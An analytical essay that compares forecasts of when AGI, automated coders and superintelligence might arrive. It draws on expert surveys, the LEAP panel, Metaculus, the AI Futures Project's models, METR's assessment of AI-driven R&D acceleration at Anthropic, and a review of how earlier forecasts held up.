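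The choice of which community to survey affects the results much more than a low response rate does. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The middle half of their median dates for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of the dates for automating all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The safety leaders had seen two more years of progress and used a less demanding definition of AGI, but selection bias probably explains much of the gap.

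The safety leaders' five-year range measures how closely their median estimates agree, but each leader's own uncertainty may be much wider. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. If 59 people all had a median of 2034 and a range as wide as Kokotajlo's, their medians would still agree exactly.

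Researchers' views also seem to depend on their employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. With only 25 interviews, this is suggestive at best, but it implies that a survey's result depends partly on how many of its respondents work at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

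### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. When the panel's average moves, the institute can check whether individuals changed their minds or whether different people happened to reply.

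The institute had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists forecast the century's main dangers and tried to persuade one another. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its forecasts about AI are now mostly of historical interest, but they still show how widely experts can disagree. Even without the most extreme 5% at either end, participants' probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

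LEAP asked its panel about AGI in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a product that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

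Most people who quote the 2050 date leave out the "if so". To remove the condition, multiply each probability by 80%.

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The conditional chance reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them, so the overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is 40%.

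Spreading the 20% chance by 2039 evenly over the years from the survey onwards gives about a 7% chance by the end of 2030. An even spread is only a guess, and someone who expects progress to accelerate would put less of the 20% in the early years. The typical safety leader surveyed in February gave AGI a 25% chance by around 2030, more than three times as high.

Multiplying a group's median answers to two questions may not give the median of its members' overall chances. For example, one panellist might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. A second might give 80% and 40%, and a third 100% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 32% and 90%, with a median of 32%. The converted LEAP figures could therefore be wrong by several percentage points, though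 this hardly matters beside a disagreement of decades.

### Fast software, slow AGI

LEAP's panellists expect AI to keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These dates are about 20 years before the experts' forecast for AGI and about 19 years before the superforecasters'.

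Those gaps show most clearly where the panel differs from people like Kokotajlo, who expects automated AI researchers to close them quickly. The panellists seem to think that AI will do a programmer's day of work fairly soon but take much longer to match good lawyers, doctors and managers, or at least to do so in a product customers can buy. They may be right, but a programmer would be badly mistaken to read "AGI in 2050" as a forecast about programming.

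The panel also gave AI a higher chance of transforming society than of meeting the AGI definition. LEAP uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is a technology of the century (level 8), agriculture is a technology of the millennium (level 9), and the emergence of humans is at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI will have reached level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will have reached level 10. That is a combined 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, compared with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but some of these experts apparently think AI could transform society without outperforming good professionals in every office job.

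### When 23% is not a probability

In 2025, LEAP gave its panellists descriptions of how AI might have progressed by 2030, including a "rapid" scenario, and asked them to estimate what share of the panel would say that reality most resembled each one. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario, but changed the wording in its report and announcement after critics, including a writer known as titotal, objected. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

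The two statements can differ a lot. Suppose that a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a probability *p*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a share *b* will choose it anyway. The forecaster should then expect a share of

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

to choose it. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of about 19%. If the panel is more confused, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, the same answer implies a probability of only 7.5%. The expected share equals the probability only if everyone on the panel will judge the matter correctly.

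The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this flaw, because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer still depends on what the panellists think their colleagues will accept as AGI, and well-informed people can disagree about that when looking at the same model, as they did over GPT-6 Astra. A panellist who expects a long quarrel over the definition should give a later date than one who expects a quick consensus, even if they agree about the technology.

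### The Metaculus dates

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 8, 2030, with a 50% chance of a date between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been June 2033 in October 2025, so it moved about two and a half years earlier in no more than a year.

According to Longterm Wiki, the question requires a single system to pass a Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it is human, to have robotic abilities, and to score highly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. None of these conditions concerns employment. A system might meet them all and still be unable to do anyone's job, or it might do most office work and fail because it lacked robotic abilities. The date is therefore not directly comparable with LEAP's 2050.

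On a separate question about a "weakly general" system, the median was September 2027, compared with June 2028 in an earlier 2026 snapshot of Metaculus. Users also gave a median of about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding the two medians gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI system.

Medians don't add up exactly, but superintelligence should hardly arrive before general AI. The discrepancy probably arises because different people answered the questions. About 1,800 users forecast the arrival of weakly general AI, but only 357 forecast the interval before superintelligence, and those 357 may well be the ones who take rapid progress most seriously. It is therefore better to read Metaculus dates separately than to combine them.

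The site is also one of the few places where people have forecast what happens to jobs after AGI, the question most workers care about. Its users expect 39.7% of the US population covered by the employment statistics to be in work five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. About a third of today's jobs would have gone without replacement. The middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%, so even the top of that range would mean some loss of employment. Only 28 people had answered, which is far too few to base a career on.

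### Surveys from before the autumn

Everyone in the table answered before November 2026, when METR published a study that put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, as Lifland and colleagues report. The AI Impacts, safety-leader and LEAP answers also predate the Navier–Stokes proof. LEAP's panellists had barely seen the spring's results, because METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its time-horizon measurements only three days before the survey closed.

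Past behaviour suggests that these groups, if asked now, would move their dates only part of the way towards 2027. LEAP asked about AI's effect on society in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. AI progressed a great deal in those nine months, but on Silver's ten-point scale the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

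Tadepalli's point that METR studied only the automation of AI research applies to the panel too. Someone who expected AI to do a full day's programming by 2028 and AGI to arrive in 2047 might accept everything METR found and move the AGI date by only a few years.

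## How do the shortest forecasts get from present evidence to a date?

The AI Futures Project publishes the most explicit method for getting from present evidence to a date. It chooses a measure of how well AI writes software, decides what level would amount to an Automated Coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human engineers), and extends the trend to that level. It then gets dates for SAR and TED-AI by simulating how research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Until November 2026, people mostly argued about how to extend the trend, but since METR's report on Anthropic they have argued more about how much AI already speeds up research.

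### From a three-hour task to a year of work

The project originally measured progress by METR's time horizon. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos could complete software tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80% success. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which is log₂ 645 ≈ 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months at four months per doubling, ending in mid-2029, or 65 months at seven months per doubling, ending in late 2031.

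Both doubling times have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures are for the horizon at 50% success, so the calculation assumes that the 80% horizon doubles equally fast. If the 89-day pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year in August 2028.

The target is much more a matter of opinion. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table shows how much the target matters under three trends. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure chosen only for illustration.

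| Horizon needed | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Four months each | Seven months each | Four months, then 10% quicker each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.7 | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| One working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 | August 2028 |
| Ten working years | 12.7 | July 2030 | September 2033 | October 2028 |

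If the trend accelerates, the choice of target hardly affects the forecast date. Going from one working year to ten adds 13 months at a steady four months per doubling, but only about four months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At that rate, an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. A forecaster who uses this sort of curve is therefore assuming that AI will be able to do software tasks of any length within a few years.

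The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the idea of an infinite horizon. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, even if some problems were still too hard for it. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential.

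The project also argues that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. The skills needed for a 1,000-year task, such as planning and noticing mistakes, are nearly the same as those for a 2,000-year task, so an AI that has mastered the first should need little improvement to manage the second.

These arguments make it plausible that the curve will eventually bend upward, but they don't show that it will do so before the horizon reaches a working year, as an early date requires. The shorter doubling times since 2023 could be the start of that bend or the result of a single change in method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that was a one-off improvement, progress may continue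 at the new, faster rate without speeding up further.

People often object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and Redwood Research estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on AI companies' own tasks. But a constant gap changes an exponential forecast little. If the true horizon is always a third of the measured one, the trend needs 1.6 more doublings, which delays the date by about six months if each doubling takes four months. The objection becomes serious if the gap widens as tasks get longer, or if a year of engineering includes things that no set of tasks measures, such as deciding what is worth building.

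METR can't yet tell us whether the gap widens. When it revised its tests in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 times were estimates. METR's best estimate of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was five hours and 20 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under three hours to over 12. The revision also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same AI models in both calculations. Over 9.3 doublings, that makes the date more than 10 months earlier.

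### titotal's objections to the curve and the code

The model published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 relied heavily on such a curve. It forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One part of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work.

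In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The main complaint was that it gave a 45% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve without a good theoretical reason or a proper test against past data. Infinitely many curves are faster than exponential. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

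The critique also found that, when run backwards, the model implied past speed-ups in AI research that nobody had observed. The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug in how the code filled in AI's effect on research speed between two dates. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections and a few of the project's own improvements, the median from the time-horizon method, using Eli Lifland's settings, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

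The corrections almost doubled the wait, from 28 months after publication to 55. That is a large error in a model that readers had taken as support for a specific year. The forecasters reply that corrections of this size are normal in a young field and can move a forecast earlier or later. They cite an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose median for transformative AI moved from about 2040 to about 2030 when a mistaken input was fixed. They agree that many curves fit the data, and concede that one of their arguments for the faster curve was wrong and the rest underdeveloped. After further thought, however, they decided that they should have given the faster curve more weight.

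titotal was right that METR's data were not enough to distinguish between the curves, so the date came mostly from the forecasters' beliefs about the future shape of the trend. The forecasters are right that someone who refuses to choose a curve still has some belief about when the milestone will arrive. The bug could be found only because they published their code. The case for the curve is theoretical, which is a reason to give wide ranges rather than to ignore the curve. The project later looked for measurements that depend less on the curve's shape.

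### Faster engineers and growing revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Since August, they have preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies.

The simple version of the shortest forecasts uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, the gain above normal speed is doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The calculation uses the gain rather than the speed-up because an engineer without AI already works at a speed of 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

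The present speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. If the gain doubles every five months and the other inputs are unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting from 4 gives September 2027. If it doubles every ten months, Kokotajlo's own starting point of 2 gives early 2030 and METR's 1.04 gives 2034.

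The five-month figure is the part of the method most open to doubt, because it comes largely from staff's reports about themselves. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up that staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain over normal speed therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

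They argue that exaggeration affects the result less than we might expect, because if staff always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true one. This is correct if the exaggeration is constant, but it may have grown as the tools became more impressive and people inside the companies talked about them more.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made them about three times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They put this multiple of value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. By these answers, the gain in value (the multiple minus 1) doubled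 about every seven months over the past year but would take about 20 months to double at the rate expected for the next, so respondents apparently did not expect exponential growth.

Measuring output doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI writes a lot of code that a person would not have bothered to write.

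Revenue is the project's third measurement. Customers pay for AI that does useful work, including the untidy work that benchmarks leave out, so revenue avoids some of the weaknesses of the other two. The forecaster still has to decide what level of revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder and how fast revenue will grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had passed $10 billion by spring 2026. If the target were $1 trillion, to take an illustrative figure, reaching it would take two years at tenfold annual growth but more than four at threefold. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's growth may slow to that of the whole industry now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Revenue also depends on things other than how good the AI is, such as prices, competition and the supply of chips.

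Lifland and colleagues found that the three measurements gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which somewhat encouraged them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The co-authors had the same data but disagreed considerably. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2070.

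### What METR saw at Anthropic

All these methods forecast a speed-up in research from indirect evidence. METR then looked for the speed-up directly. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

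The main measure METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project expects such an index to rise by roughly the same amount each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If that expectation is right, a faster rise in the index means the underlying technology is improving faster, not just that the models have reached an easier part of the test.

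Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The data from unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so a model that never went on sale still counted. But Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased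 models.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would mean that much of the acceleration never happened. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still finds the result significant, but is unsure how far it applies to more complex work.

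METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

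Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

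The redacted evidence may well strengthen METR's case, as Mowshowitz infers, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and there are some reasons to do so. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

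Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. The company's risk report, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both estimates rest on Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent, but their similarity makes it less likely that METR misread the records.

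### How much faster would researchers have to be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive if it has nearly doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better software (algorithms and training methods). METR found that growth in computing power had not sped up, so software must account for all the extra progress. For the overall rate of progress to double, software must now improve three times as fast if it supplied half of past progress, or two and a half times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

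Software progress in turn needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. A simple model treats them as equally important:

software progress = (research labour)^0.5 × (experiment computing power)^0.5

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up. Several months of faster progress will also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Her estimate roughly matches the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

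Karthik Tadepalli, who thinks the figures from those polls are far too high, rejects the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if Anthropic increased its research computing power in step with its researchers' productivity. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, which resembles the one above but has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power.

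Computing power for experiments has a large effect on Cotra's result. With Greenblatt's exponents and no allowance for used-up ideas, research labour must be 5.3 times as productive for software progress to run at two and a half times its old pace, if computing power for experiments stays on trend. The figure falls to 3 if Anthropic has twice the usual amount, and to 1.7 if it has four times the usual amount. Many programmers already report productivity gains like the last one.

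Some of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, we could reasonably count the result as partly due to AI. A forecast still needs to separate AI labour from computing power, because AI labour can keep growing as the models improve, whereas a company can double its share of chips for research only a few times before it runs short of chips for training and serving customers.

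Tadepalli also finds Google DeepMind's recovery hard to explain if AI help now decides which company leads. A company whose research was speeding up more than its rivals' should become harder to catch. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its latest Gemini models are competitive again, although DeepMind's own figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. This is only modest evidence, because DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

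### From a 1.7-fold speed-up to 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Arithmetic on METR's numbers gives about the same figure. AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so the additional pace is 0.9. Adding 80% of that, or 0.72, to the original pace of 1 gives 1.72.

Uncertainty in METR's figures carries over to this estimate. If total progress is 1.3 times the old pace, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24, and if it is three times, 2.6. Someone who accepts the figure of 1.4 based on all developers' models and attributes half of the acceleration to AI gets 1.2. On this reading METR's report is unsurprising, because 1.2 is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected this year.

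The project itself considered it a great surprise. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had forecast progress that was too slow, and they estimated dates in several other ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
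| Extend staff's reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up gained from each additional point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Earlier AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

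Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several use figures from Anthropic, and two rely directly on reports by its staff. The research-taste method estimates how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments, then projects when it will match the best human researcher. It doesn't assume that automation will speed progress up any further, so its date could be too late if it does. But research taste is harder to measure than coding, and extending a straight line through a few recent estimates is a weak way to predict it.

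Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year once a "software-only singularity" begins, meaning runaway AI improvement without more chips. Ege Erdil gives such a runaway a 10–20% chance over three years. Because the model assumes that the runaway has begun, it gives people who doubt it will happen no reason to change their minds.

The last method keeps the earlier model but discards the simulations that don't match METR's finding. This is a normal way to use new evidence, and it lets the forecasters simulate what happens after SAR. But Kokotajlo's version discards at least 96% of the simulations and relies on the few that remain. In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of an average Anthropic-style researcher in September 2026. If the model was wrong about something more basic, such as how coding ability turns into faster research, those few simulations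 may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the error but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date for SAR moved later.

The 4% is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR's methods would produce a result like this 80% of the time if AI's true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who gave the higher speed-up a 4% chance beforehand should now give it 25%. If the 10% were 2% instead, they should give it about 63%. So the report should raise the estimate of anyone who trusted the earlier model, but how much depends on how reliable METR's result is, which the redactions make hard to judge from outside.

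The November update reports that all its authors, after considering all the methods, thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

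The range for TED-AI depends on it arriving very soon after SAR. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 35% chance of TED-AI by then means that it follows in half of those cases, and a 65% chance means that it follows in 93% of them. METR's report has no bearing on the step from SAR to TED-AI, so that step has the least evidence behind it.

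## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Since early 2025, forecasts of AI companies' revenue have mostly been too low, and so have many forecasts of benchmark scores. Company leaders have tended to name dates that were too early. People who expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now were right. None of these forecasts was about human-level AI, so they are only indirect evidence about when it will arrive.

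### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of progress. Many of these forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table gives some results from both, with revenue annualised.

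| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Survey median | 40% | End of 2025 | 41% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Survey median | 88% | End of 2025 | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | Survey median | 62% | End of 2025 | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | Survey median | 60% | End of 2025 | 73% |
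| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | End of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey median | $16 billion | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

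Todd concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred. That seems right for 2026 but too strong for 2025, when the survey's median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had several more months of evidence but expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

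Todd blames his inaccurate forecasts on two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because each step roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem.

Knowing this would have helped only a forecaster who measured growth from the right starting score. The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% that December. It was 41% a year later. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing at the same rate, the score in September 2026 would have been about 90% with growth measured from the 2% score, but only about 55% with growth measured from the 24% score. The 90% forecast was nearly right, but someone forecasting at the end of 2025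 could reasonably have chosen either starting score.

Respondents underestimated revenue mainly because it grew almost fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone expected. The survey also gave them a starting figure that was several months out of date, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Todd's own median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be an overcorrection.

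The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years before the median date of 2054 in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at only 7%. Few people predicted such progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. When he assessed the forecasts, he had an obvious interest in finding that the critics were wrong, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own misses, and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions. A bigger problem is that the results are not independent. Scores on mathematics, programming and METR's tasks all rise when the same few models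 improve, so the table partly counts one surprise several times.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

The scenario in *AI 2027* contains dozens of checkable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, so an event that the scenario placed ten months after publication but that took 15 months scores 67%. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

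New data account for part of the increase from 65% to 70–90%, but the forecasters also changed what they graded. In August they dropped their benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a clear miss on SWE-bench Verified, where they had predicted 85% and the best score was 74.5%. Dropping old predictions is sensible when estimating the current pace, but it means the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

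Even a single benchmark result can be hard to grade. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from October 2025, found that the predictions for August had come true about a month late. It put Anthropic's Opus 4.1 at 80% on SWE-bench Verified, while Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5% for the same model. The higher score apparently came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel, and one commenter doubted that such a score should count. Another pointed out that a month's delay is a lot for a forecast made only four months ahead.

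The worst grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research, a speed-up that had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted this figure because so much of the scenario depends on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mainly revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had estimated that AI was making research 10% faster in April 2025 and predicted a rise to 20%. If the true figures were 2% and 12%, the speed-up grew by as much as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point it covered only a fifth of the predicted increase. This is a fair defence of the growth they predicted, but they still overestimated how useful AI was when they published.

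Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Some of the political predictions have been less accurate. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened, and leading American companies are less secure against theft than it predicted. Its biggest error was to overestimate how much the public would worry about AI, as Epoch AI's respondents also did.

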